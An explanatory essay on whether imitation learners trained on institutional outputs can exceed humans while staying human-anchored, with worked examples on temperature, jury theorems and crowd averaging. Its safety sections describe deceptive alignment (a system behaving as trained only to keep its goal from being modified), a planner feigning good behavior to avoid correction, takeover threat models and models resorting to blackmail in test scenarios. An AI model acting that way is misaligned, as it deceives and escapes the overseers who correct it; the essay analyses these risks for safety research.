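# Can AI that learns from institutional outputs be superhuman and still human-anchored?

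## What does it mean to imitate an institution instead of a person?

Imitation learning trains an AI system to reproduce what a demonstrator does. The demonstrator may be one person, such as a driver whose steering a program copies, or the millions of people whose writing is used to train a language model. Training only makes the system's behavior more like the demonstrator's and does not reward it for good results. Some researchers consider this safer than training a system to maximize a reward. *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* (Cohen and Hutter, 2025) argues that even advanced imitation learners would probably not cause human extinction.

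People rarely do their best work alone. A scientific journal, an encyclopedia or an appeals court produces work that its members would not have produced by themselves, and an AI system can learn from that work as readily as from one person's notes. Imitating institutions might therefore address the usual objection to imitating people, which is that it limits a system to what people can do. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), an analysis of how to use predictive AI safely, finds no reason to expect pure imitation to make a model more capable than the humans it copies. Whether a system that imitates an institution could be more capable than any person and still stay tied to human behavior depends on what exactly it copies, and how.

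### Learning by prediction

Language models are the most familiar imitation learners. During training, a model reads a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next word (strictly, every next token, which is a word or a piece of one). It receives a penalty, called cross-entropy loss, which is larger when it gave less probability to the word the author actually wrote. Training then adjusts the model's internal numbers to make that word a little more probable. The penalty does not measure whether the text is true. To write, the model picks a word according to its probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats.

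Suppose Ana, Boris and Carla each write a third of the replies to a recurring question on a legal help forum, and the question has one right answer and one wrong one. Ana answers correctly 90 percent of the time, and Boris and Carla 60 percent each, so 70 percent of the archived replies are right. The average of their answer probabilities, weighted by how many replies each person writes, is called the mixture distribution. *Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) shows that a perfect imitation learner with unlimited data reproduces exactly this distribution. It behaves as if it picked one of the three people at random for each reply, so it is also right 70 percent of the time. An average cannot exceed its largest member, so the learner cannot beat Ana on this question. It does get closer to her accuracy if she writes more of the replies. If she writes eight of every ten, it is right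 84 percent of the time.

A setting called temperature changes how the model picks from its probabilities, with no further training. At temperature 1, the model reproduces them as learned. At any other temperature T, the software raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so they add to 1. With the 70 percent archive, the model gives the right answer about 84 percent of the time at temperature 0.5 and about 97 percent at 0.25, which is better than Ana. Near 0, it always gives the more probable answer. Zhang and colleagues treat low temperature as a majority vote among the demonstrators, which helps only when the majority is right. If 45 percent of the replies had been right, a temperature near 0 would have produced the wrong answer every time. A model at low temperature is also no longer strictly imitating, since neither Ana nor the forum as a whole answers that consistently.

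In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own answers, a scorer rates them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more probable. *Controllable AI* (2026) contrasts the earlier stages of training, which fit the model to fixed data, with reinforcement learning, which maximizes the expected reward over the model's own outputs. On the forum question, a scorer that rewards the right answer pushes the learner toward giving it 100 percent of the time, whatever Boris and Carla wrote. A scorer that rewards the wrong answer by mistake pushes that share toward 0. If the scorer rewards some third answer that nobody on the forum would give, the learner can end up giving that one if it produces it once. An imitation learner has no score to exploit, but without a score it also has no way of knowing that Ana was the one to follow.

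### Four kinds of training material

Each forum post is the work of one person, and nobody checked it before it went up. Any combining of views happens inside the learner.

Accepted scientific papers are written by individuals or small teams and have passed a filter. Suppose an editor reads the forum replies and publishes nine in ten of the right ones and one in ten of the wrong ones. Out of 100 replies, 63 right ones and 3 wrong ones get through, so the published archive is 95 percent right. A learner that imitates this archive at temperature 1 beats Ana without departing from what it imitated, because the editor has already removed most of the wrong answers, as low temperature did before. This depends on the editor being able to recognize a right answer. An editor who preferred confident prose would shift the archive toward confidence instead. Real referees also ask for changes, so most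 published papers are to some degree joint work.

Many editors add, cut and reword the text of a Wikipedia article, so a single sentence may have several authors. No weighting of the individual editors reproduces a text that none of them would have written alone. We therefore have to treat the group as the demonstrator, and the learner imitates the outcome of the group's process. We also can't calculate the article's accuracy from the accuracy of its editors, because so much depends on what they tell one another.

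Court rulings are records of collective decisions. A panel of judges votes, and the ruling reports the outcome, usually with reasons and sometimes with a dissent. If Ana, Boris and Carla voted independently on the forum question and a clerk recorded the majority's answer, the record would be right about 79 percent of the time. That is better than the 70 percent of the pool and worse than Ana alone, because the voting rule gives her no extra weight. (A temperature near 0 does better than the panel because it works like a poll of the entire archive, in which the chance slips of three individual votes wash out.)

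An institutional output is any artifact that went through selection, editing, review or joint production by several people before it was recorded. This includes papers, encyclopedia articles and rulings, but not raw forum posts. Real training sets contain both kinds of text. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) puts the model's text at more than 10 trillion tokens and lists academic and patent repositories, legal and government resources, reference works and community sites among its sources, but gives no proportions. Such a model therefore learns an average over people and institutions, and the prompt strongly influences which of them dominate. For example, text that looks like the opening of a judgment makes the language of judgments more probable.

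### Where the question came from

*Just Imitate Humans?*, a 2019 forum post by Michael Cohen, gives the simplest form of the idea. Cohen proposed putting a group of people in a house with a computer, showing them images, videos and audio files, and recording what they typed in response. A program would learn the group's behavior from those keystrokes, and its operators would then freeze it. The program would thus imitate a household, and whatever the housemates typed after talking it over would be joint work. Cohen argued that such imitations would be useful because they could run much faster than a person thinks, in very many copies, and he asked whether that would be enough to prevent anyone from building a dangerous AI of another kind.

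A year earlier, *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) proposed building the group out of the model itself. In this method, called amplification, a model learns from a person who works with several copies of it, and may come to approximate a huge team of copies of that person.

In *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (*Science*, 2025), the social scientists Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues class large models with writing, print, markets and bureaucracies, as means by which people use information that others have gathered. They argue that it is a mistake to see the models primarily as intelligent agents. They mainly compare them to market prices. A price compresses what countless buyers and sellers know into one number, which lets people trade without understanding how the goods were made. Election results and figures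 for gross domestic product are similar summaries. All of these are lossy, meaning that they leave out most of the detail and it can't be recovered from them. On this account a language model is a lossy summary of a vast body of text, which users can rework on request. Someone who asks a chatbot for help with a cover letter is dealing indirectly with thousands of earlier applicants and with the workers who rated the model's answers. Farrell and Shalizi extend the argument in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology*, adding that someone with the right access to a model and its corpus can trace an output back to particular texts and their authors.

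If this view is right, a model does some of an institution's work even when it learns from unreviewed forum posts, because it aggregates them itself. Aggregation can therefore happen in the institution or in the model. A court combines its judges' opinions under published rules that people can contest, while a model combines its sources by whatever average makes the next word most predictable. Farrell and colleagues also point out that institutions can fail collectively. Central banks reduced the financial economy to a few key variables and paid little attention to housing, where instability built up until the crisis of 2008. Farrell and colleagues expect large models to have a comparable weakness, being most accurate in common situations and least accurate in rare or new ones.

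They are less convincing when they claim that these systems simply sample text, with no conception of truth, and that more data and computing power will not change this. That describes a pure imitation learner fairly well, but it is less accurate for the systems companies now sell, which are also trained against tests of whether an answer is correct.

### Superhuman and human-anchored

People call a system superhuman for different reasons. One is that it covers more subjects than any single contributor to its training data. *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a chatbot that can converse equally well about cryptography, international law and Dostoevsky. Hardly any individual can do that, yet a specialist may still match the chatbot on each subject. An imitation learner can easily acquire this breadth, so long as lawyers wrote most of its training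 text about law and cryptographers wrote most of its training text about cryptography.

A harder standard is to be more accurate than every contributor on the same questions, as the forum model was when it scored 97 percent and Ana scored 90. Zhang and colleagues use "transcendence" for any case where a model outscores its best demonstrator. A higher score can come from breadth rather than greater accuracy. A model that only equals the lawyer on law and the cryptographer on cryptography will beat both on an exam that covers both subjects.

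"Superhuman" on its own means better than every individual contributor at the task in question. Being better than the whole institution is harder still, and claiming it requires separate evidence. A model that learned from a court's rulings would have to decide cases better than the court does with its arguments, deliberation and votes, so outperforming each judge sitting alone would not be enough.

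"Human-anchored" is also ambiguous. It can mean that a system stays close to human behavior in probability, which an observer can check, for instance by never making an act much more probable than its demonstrators do. At a temperature near 0, the forum model gives the right answer with a probability of about 1, compared with 0.7 in the archive, a ratio of 1.43. KL divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution departs from another, averages the logarithms of such ratios. It is 0 when the distributions match and about 0.36 here. The ratios multiply over successive choices, so after a hundred independent choices, the model's chosen sequence is about three quadrillion times as probable as it was in the archive. Anyone who promises that a system will stay close to human behavior therefore needs to specify whether the promise covers single steps or whole documents.

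The other meaning is that the system shares human aims, and closeness in probability does not guarantee this. A model that perfectly imitates the emails of fraudsters has a divergence of 0 from its demonstrators. Conversely, a system with admirable aims might pursue them by means that no person would have tried. A commenter on Cohen's post argued that a safe imitation would have to model human values accurately. Cohen replied that small or moderate errors did not look catastrophic, because modeling people as wholly indifferent to human life would be an extreme mistake about how they behave. His reply treats similar behavior as evidence of similar aims. That is reasonable for one household of well-meaning people, but less obviously so for an organization whose members want different things.

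### How companies build today's leading models

No leading model learns purely by imitation. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), developers usually pre-train a model on an enormous body of text and other data to produce a "base model", then refine it in post-training, which is where reinforcement learning takes place. The reward sometimes reflects human preferences, and for mathematics and computer code it can come from checking whether the answer is correct.

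The companies' documents fit this picture. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company's reasoning models learn through reinforcement learning to try different strategies and recognize their mistakes. Google (2026) lists instruction data, reinforcement learning data and human-preference data for Gemini's post-training. Anthropic reports that after pretraining Claude Fable 5.1, it trained the model toward the values in Claude's constitution, the company's statement of how the model should behave. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, describes further imitation of chosen examples, then reinforcement learning, then distillation, in which one model learns to match the outputs of another. For the earlier *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the company used reinforcement learning to train a separate specialist model for each of several fields, such as mathematics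 and coding, and then trained a single model to imitate them all.

Pretraining data also includes text written by AI models. OpenAI used GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 to generate some of the data for GPT-6 Astra, so Astra partly imitates models that had already been trained with reinforcement learning.

*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) describes all cutting-edge language models as reinforcement learners that a KL penalty keeps close to a purely predictive base model. A superhuman score from one of these models is therefore weak evidence of what imitation alone can achieve. To find out, researchers have to study base models, or train small models on demonstrators whose skill they can measure.

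## Why is imitating humans thought to be safe?

Cohen and Hutter argue in *AI Magazine* that an advanced imitation learner will probably not take total control over humanity and then let it die out. No human has ever gained such control, and very few people would accept human extinction if they had it. An observer could therefore easily tell an AI that did both from a human. An advanced imitation learner will probably imitate humans too well to be told apart so easily.

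An imitator is trained to copy people, so a more powerful one should be a closer copy, whereas a more powerful reward-seeker will find more ways of getting a high score, including harmful ones. Cohen and Hutter therefore expect a rigorous argument from anyone who predicts that imitators will cause extinction. They also want regulators to restrict long-term planning agents, which are systems trained to be as competent as possible at reaching distant goals. They don't want these restrictions delayed by bundling them with burdensome rules for imitators.

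The first premise is weaker than it looks. Nobody has controlled all of humanity, but that is probably because nobody could, and many rulers have taken as much as they could hold. We have little evidence of what a person would do with the ability to control everyone, and an imitator that thinks much faster than a person and runs in millions of copies might have that ability. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026), from the research organization LawZero, also treats human-like drives combined with superhuman capabilities as potentially dangerous. The second premise is stronger, since even an absolute ruler has family and friends and generally wants subjects. The argument is therefore stronger against extinction than against tyranny, which Cohen and Hutter do not claim to rule out.

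### A learner that asks for help

All of this assumes that the learner imitates well even in situations that its training data did not include. Small errors can lead it into such situations. A program that copies a driver's steering may drift toward the edge of the road, where the driver never went. It has no examples to follow there, so its next action is likely to be worse. Ross and Bagnell showed in 2010 that in the simplest kind of imitation learning, the possible error grows with the square of the length of the run.

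Earlier theory dealt with this by assuming that the learner could start again after each mistake. In *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021) instead studied a learner that never restarts and keeps learning from the demonstrator while it acts. Their result shows what a guarantee of safe imitation could look like, though Cohen and Hutter's argument does not rely on it.

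The learner begins with a list of hypotheses about how the demonstrator behaves, gives each a starting probability, and updates these probabilities as it watches. At every step it considers only the leading hypotheses. A hypothesis qualifies if its probability is at least a small fraction, α, of the total for itself and all those ranked above it. The learner takes each possible action with the lowest probability that any leading hypothesis assigns to it. When the leading hypotheses disagree, these lowest probabilities add up to less than 1, and the learner hands the decision to the demonstrator with the remaining probability.

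Suppose that the demonstrator is a clerk who handles invoices, and that three hypotheses about the clerk remain:

| Action | Hypothesis 1 | Hypothesis 2 | Hypothesis 3 | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay the invoice | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.60 |
| Hold it | 0.30 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.30 |
| Send the money to another account | 0 | 0.01 | 0 | 0 |

The lowest values add up to 0.90. The learner therefore pays with probability 0.60, holds with probability 0.30 and asks the clerk with the remaining 0.10. It never diverts the money on its own, because two of the hypotheses give that action zero probability. A learner that averaged the three hypotheses would divert about one payment in 300.

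The proof's two main assumptions are that the demonstrator's true behavior is among the hypotheses on the list, and that the world responds to an action in the same way whoever chose it. The list may be infinitely long and could contain every computer program that runs within some time limit. Under these assumptions, if the true hypothesis starts with probability w, it stays among the leading ones forever with probability at least 1 − α/w. Requests for help also become rarer over time.

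As long as the true hypothesis is among the leading ones, the probability that the learner takes an action on its own is never higher than the probability that the demonstrator would take it. Including the times the learner asks the demonstrator, an action can be at most twice as probable in a single step as it would be with the demonstrator in charge. The theorem extends this to a limit on the probability of any event over a whole run, and the limit is lower for events that would be less likely with the demonstrator in charge. For very improbable events, it is roughly t²s/(ln(1/p))³, where p is the event's probability under the demonstrator and t is the number of steps. The constant s is larger when there are more possible actions, when α is smaller, and when w is smaller.

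This guarantee is numerically very weak. For 100 invoices, with w at 1/2 and α at 0.01, s is 180 million. The limit on the probability of some disaster then falls below 1 percent only if the clerk's own chance of causing it is less than about 1 in 10^24,500. Over so short a run, allowing the probability to double at each step gives a better limit, because a chance below 1 in 10^33 is enough. The theorem gives the better limit only over tens of billions of steps, when requests for help have become rare. The true hypothesis also has up to a 2 percent chance of dropping out of the leading group, in which case neither limit applies. The result is therefore mainly useful for things the demonstrator would never do.

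The method did much better in a simulation than the theorem guarantees. The demonstrator was a travel agent who recommended restaurants to three clients, each of whom would quit if the recommendations clearly didn't match their tastes. The learner started with about half a million hypotheses. It completed 20 runs of 32,768 steps each, and roughly 12,000 steps per run called for a recommendation. It asked the agent for help an average of 487 times per run, and no client ever quit. But the true hypothesis was on the list by design, and Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that this is infeasible in many real settings, where no computer model matches a person exactly. Language models also don't follow this procedure. They can't consult an author mid-sentence, so their safety depends on the informal argument.

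### Would a learner mistake skill for optimal planning?

In *Imitation learning considered unsafe?*, the machine learning researcher David Krueger (2019) worried about models that imitate people closely but not exactly. People's decisions involve planning, so a flexible model that favors simple explanations should learn something close to a planning process. Krueger explained in a comment that such a model would tend to prefer this to something like a lookup table of past decisions. But it probably won't learn exactly the process people use. A person might plan only a certain distance ahead, or care only up to a point about any outcome, and the learned process might lack those limits. Without them, it would likely seek whatever helps with many different goals, which could make it dangerous.

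Cohen and Hutter restate the worry as the claim that "accomplish X" is often a simpler idea than "accomplish X as a human would". A learner trained on people doing X skillfully might learn the simpler idea and then do X optimally. For most goals, the optimal way to be sure of success may be to take control of everything first.

Cohen and Hutter reply that a learner has to account for all of its data. Suppose someone spends half an hour comparing flights and then buys a ticket. A model of this person as an optimal ticket-buyer would predict weeks of further searching, and training would penalize that error. The learner could treat people as human in most situations and as optimal in a few, but it would then need a separate exception for each of the few, so its model would no longer be simple. Even people's most strenuous efforts are easy to distinguish from optimal planning in this extreme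 sense. Cohen and Hutter give the examples of agonizing for hours over the wording of a paper and manufacturing ever smaller chips, which people do without first taking over the world to improve their chances of success.

This reply assumes that human data contains a lot of clearly non-optimal behavior. Cohen and Hutter consider a dataset of only optimal actions, and answer that people could not assemble one because they generally can't recognize which actions are optimal. That seems right, but Krueger's worry would still apply if the data only left out most signs of human limits, such as false starts and early stopping. Editors of institutional outputs remove many of those signs.

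The reply is also more convincing about the end of training than about the middle. A network might learn to plan in general before it learned the limits of human planning. Further training should correct this, and a network in training usually cannot act on the world. But the correction could fail if the half-trained planner behaved well only to avoid being corrected, a possibility Hubinger and co-authors raised.

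In 2016, Paul Christiano raised another objection that also depends on which explanation of the data is simplest. A predictor might give weight to the hypothesis that intelligent beings elsewhere are broadcasting its data and will insert well-timed errors to gain influence over our world. Cohen and Hutter answer that a simpler hypothesis is that the data comes from a world like ours, without any beings broadcasting it.

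### Does predicting a planner require one?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on extinction risk from AI, argued in 2023 that anything that can simulate a person doing mathematics or means-end reasoning (choosing actions because they lead to a goal) must contain the ability to do those things. The fear is that this ability, once inside a predictor, will be turned toward gaining control over people.

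Cohen and Hutter make two points against this. First, human means-end reasoning is fairly good but a bit lazy. Predicting people requires that kind of reasoning, and nobody has shown that it also requires the kind that would use every available resource. Second, a planning routine takes in a goal, a set of possible actions and an account of their effects, and returns a plan. Suppose a model has to predict the emails of a manager who wants computers built, and works out a plan for building them along the way. The plan includes sending emails and paying suppliers, but the model does neither by working it out. To act on the world, the routine would have to plan over the model's own outputs, and predicting the manager doesn't require that. If a company connected the model to a real email account, the emails would go out, but a faithful imitator would send the emails the manager would send, with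 the manager's aims and limits.

Yudkowsky (2023) also argued, in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, that predicting a text can be harder than writing it. He imagined a web page that lists large numbers, each followed by the two primes that multiply to give it. A person can write the list easily by choosing the primes and multiplying them. A model reading from left to right sees the product first and has to factor it, which for large primes is far beyond any person. Similarly, researchers write a results section after running the experiment, while the model has to guess what they found. Yudkowsky concluded that training on prediction keeps rewarding improvement beyond the human level, and that a system shaped by such a task would be unlikely to think as humans do.

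This challenges the assumption that imitation limits a system to human ability. A perfect imitator of the list would factor numbers that nobody could factor, while still imitating a page that a person wrote. Predicting finished records may therefore require more ability than writing them did. It is less clear how much of this ability a real system would learn. The AI researcher Jan Kulveit objected in a reply that real systems have limited computing power and will use it where a given amount reduces error most. People would also gain from predicting lottery numbers, but that hasn't made them good at it. Christiano compared the task to a game of rock paper scissors in which each player sees the opponent's move in advance, but encrypted. Perfect play would require breaking the encryption, but a player can win a third of the games without doing anything difficult.

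One reader of *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* complained that the post shows only that the training task is prediction, not how the trained system works. Christiano's reply offers a way to investigate this. He agreed with Yudkowsky that a language model is a predictor and would, in the limit, become much smarter than a human. He then asked whether a model does its most useful thinking in order to predict what a human would say, or by predicting it. The first kind of thinking is upstream of the imitation because it produces it, while the second is downstream because the model gets it from copying the steps people take when they think.

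Christiano suggested comparing two forecasts to test whether a model's ability comes partly from copying human reasoning. In the first, the model directly predicts how a news story will turn out. In the second, it predicts what a person would write while working through the same question step by step. If the second forecast is better, some of the model's ability comes from copying. He thought the direct forecast would be better in some respects, because models pick up knowledge about news stories that people lack. But he expected copied reasoning to be more useful for most economically valuable work, and expected AI to transform the world well before models became too strong to benefit from it.

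Planning that results from imitation should come with human aims and limits, to the extent that the imitation is accurate, so Cohen and Hutter's basic argument applies to it. Planning that produces the imitation, by contrast, aims at accurate prediction, and nothing about that aim is human. Yudkowsky raised an objection in 2008 about this second kind of planning. He imagined that the part of a predictor that decides where to direct its attention might conclude that taking over the world would make its predictions more accurate. Cohen and Hutter reply that this part's choices have only ever affected the calculation it belongs to. The simplest account of its situation therefore gives it no way to affect the outside world, so it would have no reason to try.

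### Could a hidden goal survive training?

A system with the wrong goal might imitate people perfectly for as long as imitation served that goal. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger et al., 2019) calls this deceptive alignment. In the paper's example, a robot crosses a small grid five times. Its designers want it to reach corner A, but its own goal is to reach corner B as often as possible. Training happens only after each of the first two crossings, and it changes the robot's goal to A if the robot went to B. A robot that heads straight for B therefore gets there only once. A robot that knows how the training works can reach B three times by going to A on the first two crossings. During training, it behaves exactly like a robot whose goal is A.

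The paper lists three conditions for this to happen. The system's goal has to extend beyond the next training update. The system has to know that training is selecting it for some objective and have an idea of what that objective is. It also has to expect the threat of modification to end eventually.

Cohen and Hutter first object that the paper's examples all involve agents trained by reward, so the argument must be adapted to apply to imitators. In the adapted version, a goal-seeking part of the network makes the network imitate people well during training so that training won't change its goal, then pursues that goal after release. They give two reasons to doubt this version.

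One reply to the worry that an imitator might contain a goal-seeking part is that such a part would have no need to believe its choices matter after the network's next update. Training produces and keeps it only because it helps the network make its current prediction, and nothing it has done has had a visible effect beyond that. It need not assume, as people do, that the world will still be there after it acts, or think of a later, altered network as itself. A goal-seeker with these extra beliefs would be more complicated and so less likely to arise. This reply is weaker for language models than for most systems, because their training text includes many explanations of how people train and release them. Cohen and Hutter would answer that knowing these facts is different from treating one's own outputs as a way to influence what happens later.

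Cohen and Hutter's other reason is that training would gradually remove the goal-seeker. To imitate people, the network must contain some part that works out what a human would do. During training, the goal-seeker only approves that part's answer, which takes no intelligence. Training should therefore replace the goal-seeker with something that always approves, or reuse its parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) to improve predictions, for instance by spotting exceptions. The goal-seeker could not prevent this, because approving the human answer is its only safe choice, and a single choice gives it no control over how training changes thousands of parameters. Sharing parameters with the imitating part would preserve it only for a while. Similarly, if a network learns to identify both the subject of a picture and the artist on a recording, and training then stops using recordings,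 it will gradually lose the ability to identify artists.

Cohen and Hutter admit that the argument is not conclusive, since it depends on how future networks are built. But Hubinger, the lead author of the 2019 paper, now largely agrees with them about imitators. *Conditioning Predictive Models*, which Hubinger co-wrote in 2023, described predictive models as the easiest case its authors knew of for inner alignment, which means ensuring that a trained system has the goal its training was meant to give it. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), Hubinger reported that models trained only to predict had remained predictors even as they grew much larger. He lowered his estimate of the chance that pretraining alone would produce catastrophic misalignment from 5–10 percent at the start of 2024 to 1–5 percent. His 2024 estimate for reward training on long real-world tasks was 20–25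 percent, and he still considered such training the most concerning threat.

The last of the six objections comes from a 2022 short story by Gwern Branwen, in which a model comes to believe it is the superintelligence in a story and acts accordingly. Cohen and Hutter reply that human authors don't know how to take over the world, so a faithful continuation of the story would describe a takeover without including a workable plan. This reply addresses extinction better than lesser harms such as blackmail, which needs no superhuman plan and which human authors know how to write. Some companies' models have resorted to blackmail in fictional test scenarios, and Hubinger traces such over-the-top behavior to personas that the models picked up from fiction about AI.

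### What the argument covers

Cohen and Hutter's argument covers a learner that imitates people faithfully, runs as trained and is not later trained with rewards. Each condition excludes some systems. A small network trained on little data may imitate badly, and its mistakes need not resemble human ones. A model sampled at low temperature does not run as trained.

Even a model that runs as trained can outperform its demonstrators if the prompt gives it information they never had. In the discussion of Yudkowsky's post, Tom Shlomi pointed out that some chess records list the winner before the moves. A good enough predictor trained on such records could play superhuman chess if the prompt listed its side as the winner. Its moves would be correct predictions given that result, which no human player knows while choosing moves.

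The condition about rewards excludes the most systems. Cohen and Hutter see little risk in imitators but more in reinforcement learning agents that plan over the long term. No leading model learns purely by imitation, so the argument applies to base models but not to the products companies make from them.

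## When does a group judge better than its best member?

An imitation learner that runs as trained performs about as well as its demonstrator. A learner that imitates a group can therefore outperform every member on the same questions only if the group's joint answers are better than its best member's. Most well-known results about the wisdom of crowds support only a weaker claim.

The classic data come from a competition at a livestock show in Plymouth, where visitors paid sixpence to guess what an ox would weigh after slaughter and dressing. In 1907, the statistician Francis Galton analyzed 787 of the guesses. The median was 1,207 pounds, 0.8 percent above the recorded weight of 1,198. *Revisiting Francis Galton's Forecasting Competition* (Wallis, 2014) corrected some errors in the data and found that the mean guess matched the weight exactly.

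Galton compared the average competitor with the average voter. Perry-Coste (1907), in *Not a Vox Populi, but a Vox Expertorum*, objected that most entrants in such competitions were probably butchers, farmers and others who judged cattle for a living. Galton himself expected as much, according to *Statistical Investigations*, a chapter of Karl Pearson's biography of him. The data show that the errors of experienced people can cancel out, not that amateurs can beat experts. They also can't show that the crowd beat its best member, because there was only one ox. Somebody may have guessed its exact weight by luck, and identifying the best judge would take guesses on many oxen.

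### Majority votes

The Marquis de Condorcet published the first mathematical result about group judgment in 1785. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* describes it as a result about majority votes between two options, one of them correct. Condorcet assumed that every voter has the same chance of being right, that this chance is above one half, and that the votes are independent, meaning that one voter's mistake doesn't make another's more likely. Under these conditions, among groups with an odd number of voters, a larger group is more likely to be right than a smaller one, and the chance approaches 100 percent as the group grows.

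Suppose each voter is independently right 60 percent of the time. Three voters are all right with probability 0.6³, or 0.216, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.6² × 0.4, or 0.432. The majority is therefore right about 65 percent of the time. With 11 voters this rises to 75 percent, and with 101 voters to 98 percent.

If each voter is right only 40 percent of the time, the same arithmetic makes larger groups less accurate. A majority vote is right 35 percent of the time with three voters, 25 percent with 11 and 2 percent with 101, so a single voter does better than any larger jury. Voters are more often wrong than right on some real questions. In the laboratory experiments of *Networked crowds answer tricky questions poorly*, groups easily went wrong on questions that suggest one compelling but wrong answer, even when participants could have worked out the right one by logic.

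Condorcet's voters are all equally good, so a group that beats the average voter also beats the best one. When voters are unequal, a group can beat the average voter and still lose to the best. The panel of Ana, Boris and Carla did worse than Ana alone because she is right four times out of five when the other two outvote her. The panel would beat Ana only if Boris and Carla were each right more than 75 percent of the time. It would take about forty independent voters as good as Boris to match Ana's 90 percent.

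Independence is hard to achieve, because voters often share evidence. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2016) argue in *Jury Theorems* that the assumption of independence is in fundamental tension with the assumption that voters are usually right. For example, suppose four questions in five are ordinary, and each voter is right on them 70 percent of the time. The fifth is misleading, and each voter is right on it only 20 percent of the time. Each voter is then right 60 percent of the time, as before. But a majority of 101 voters is right only 80 percent of the time instead of 98 percent, because it gets nearly all the misleading questions wrong, and adding voters can't raise its accuracy past 80 percent. We could restore independence by considering the ordinary and misleading questions separately, but voters are usually wrong on the misleading ones.

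### Averages

For numerical estimates, an exact identity relates the group's error to its members' errors. Let T be the true value, x one person's estimate and m the mean of all the estimates. That person's error is x − T, which equals (x − m) + (m − T). Squaring it gives (x − m)² + (m − T)² + 2(x − m)(m − T). When we average this over everyone, the last term disappears, because distances from a mean always add up to zero. The average of (x − m)² is the variance of the estimates, so:

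group's squared error = average individual squared error − variance of the estimates

Suppose the ox weighs 1,200 pounds and three judges guess 1,150, 1,210 and 1,330. Their squared errors are 2,500, 100 and 16,900, which average 6,500. The variance of the guesses is 5,600. Subtracting the variance from the average squared error gives the group's squared error, 900. This matches the group's mean guess of 1,230, which is 30 pounds too high.

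The social scientist Scott Page calls this the diversity prediction theorem. *Neural Network Ensembles, Cross Validation, and Active Learning* (Krogh and Vedelsby, 1994) gives the machine learning version, for the combined output of several neural networks. The combined network's error equals the networks' average error minus their disagreement, which Krogh and Vedelsby call "ambiguity". Researchers can estimate ambiguity from unlabeled data, because measuring it does not require knowing the right answers.

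Because a variance is never negative, the identity guarantees that the group does at least as well as its average member, but not that it does as well as its best. In the example, the second judge was only 10 pounds off and beat the group. Even a group that beats its average member can be far off, because a few wild guesses greatly increase the average squared error. Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011), in *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect*, asked students in Zurich for Switzerland's population density, which was 184 people per square kilometer. The mean of their first guesses was 2,644. Over six such questions, the mean was closer to the truth than an individual's first guess in only 21 percent of cases. The geometric mean, which gives less weight to huge guesses because it averages their logarithms, was 132 for population density. On the logarithmic scale,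 averaging beat the individual in 77 percent of cases.

The identity also doesn't justify adding diversity for its own sake, and *Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem* (2023) criticizes how Page and others have used it. If a fourth judge guesses that the ox weighs 1,630 pounds, the variance rises from 5,600 to 34,200. But the average individual error rises even more, so the group's error grows from 30 pounds to 130.

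The mean can still beat the best judge over many questions. Suppose that no judge tends to guess too high or too low, and that the judges' errors are unrelated. Then the mean of n judges has a lower expected squared error than the best judge if every other judge's expected squared error is less than n + 1 times the best judge's. The other judges' typical errors can therefore be almost twice as large as the best judge's in a group of three, and more than three times as large in a group of ten. Under these conditions, averaging is a good choice when no one knows who the best judge is.

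### Shared mistakes

This changes when judges tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose each of n judges has errors with variance s², and the errors of any two judges have correlation r. The variance of their mean is the sum of n variances and n(n − 1) shared terms of size rs², all divided by n². This simplifies to:

s²(r + (1 − r)/n)

Adding judges shrinks the second part toward zero but does not change the first. At r = 0.2, the variance of the mean cannot fall below s²/5, the variance for five independent judges. The table gives the number of independent judges that would be as accurate as a correlated group.

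| Judges in the group | r = 0 | r = 0.05 | r = 0.2 | r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 4.2 | 2.8 | 1.7 |
| 20 | 20 | 10.3 | 4.2 | 1.9 |
| 100 | 100 | 16.8 | 4.8 | 2.0 |
| Unlimited | Unlimited | 20 | 5 | 2 |

Because of this limit, a good enough expert can beat the mean of a crowd of any size. At r = 0.2, the expert's average squared error must be less than a fifth of the typical member's, which makes their typical error less than about 45 percent of the typical member's. People who trained at the same schools and read the same sources may well have errors this strongly correlated, and the errors of copies of one AI model may be even more correlated.

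Shared mistakes are also hard to notice from inside the group. In a large group with r = 0.2, the estimates have a variance of about 0.8s², which is the part of the error that averaging removes. The remaining 0.2s² doesn't show up as disagreement. Measuring ambiguity on unlabeled data has the same limitation, since networks that all make the same mistake have no ambiguity.

### When people see each other's answers

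Members of an institution usually talk before they reach a judgment, which might make their mistakes more alike. To test this, Lorenz and colleagues put 144 students into 12 groups of 12. Students sat in separate cubicles and answered six questions about geography and crime, giving five estimates for each. They earned money for every estimate within 40 percent of the truth, and more for closer ones. Between estimates, they saw no one else's answers for two of the questions, the group's mean for two, and everyone's earlier estimates for the other two.

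Lorenz and colleagues found that seeing other answers made students' estimates vary much less but did not significantly reduce the group's error, measured on a logarithmic scale. The truth also ended up closer to the edge of the group's range. On a scale from 0, when the truth lies outside the group's 12 estimates, to 6, when it lies in the middle of them, social influence lowered groups' scores by about one point. The students nevertheless became more confident.

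Variance fell while the group's error stayed about the same, so by the diversity identity the average student must have become more accurate. The students' copying from one another mainly harmed anyone relying on the group for advice, who could mistake the twelve similar answers it produced for strong evidence.

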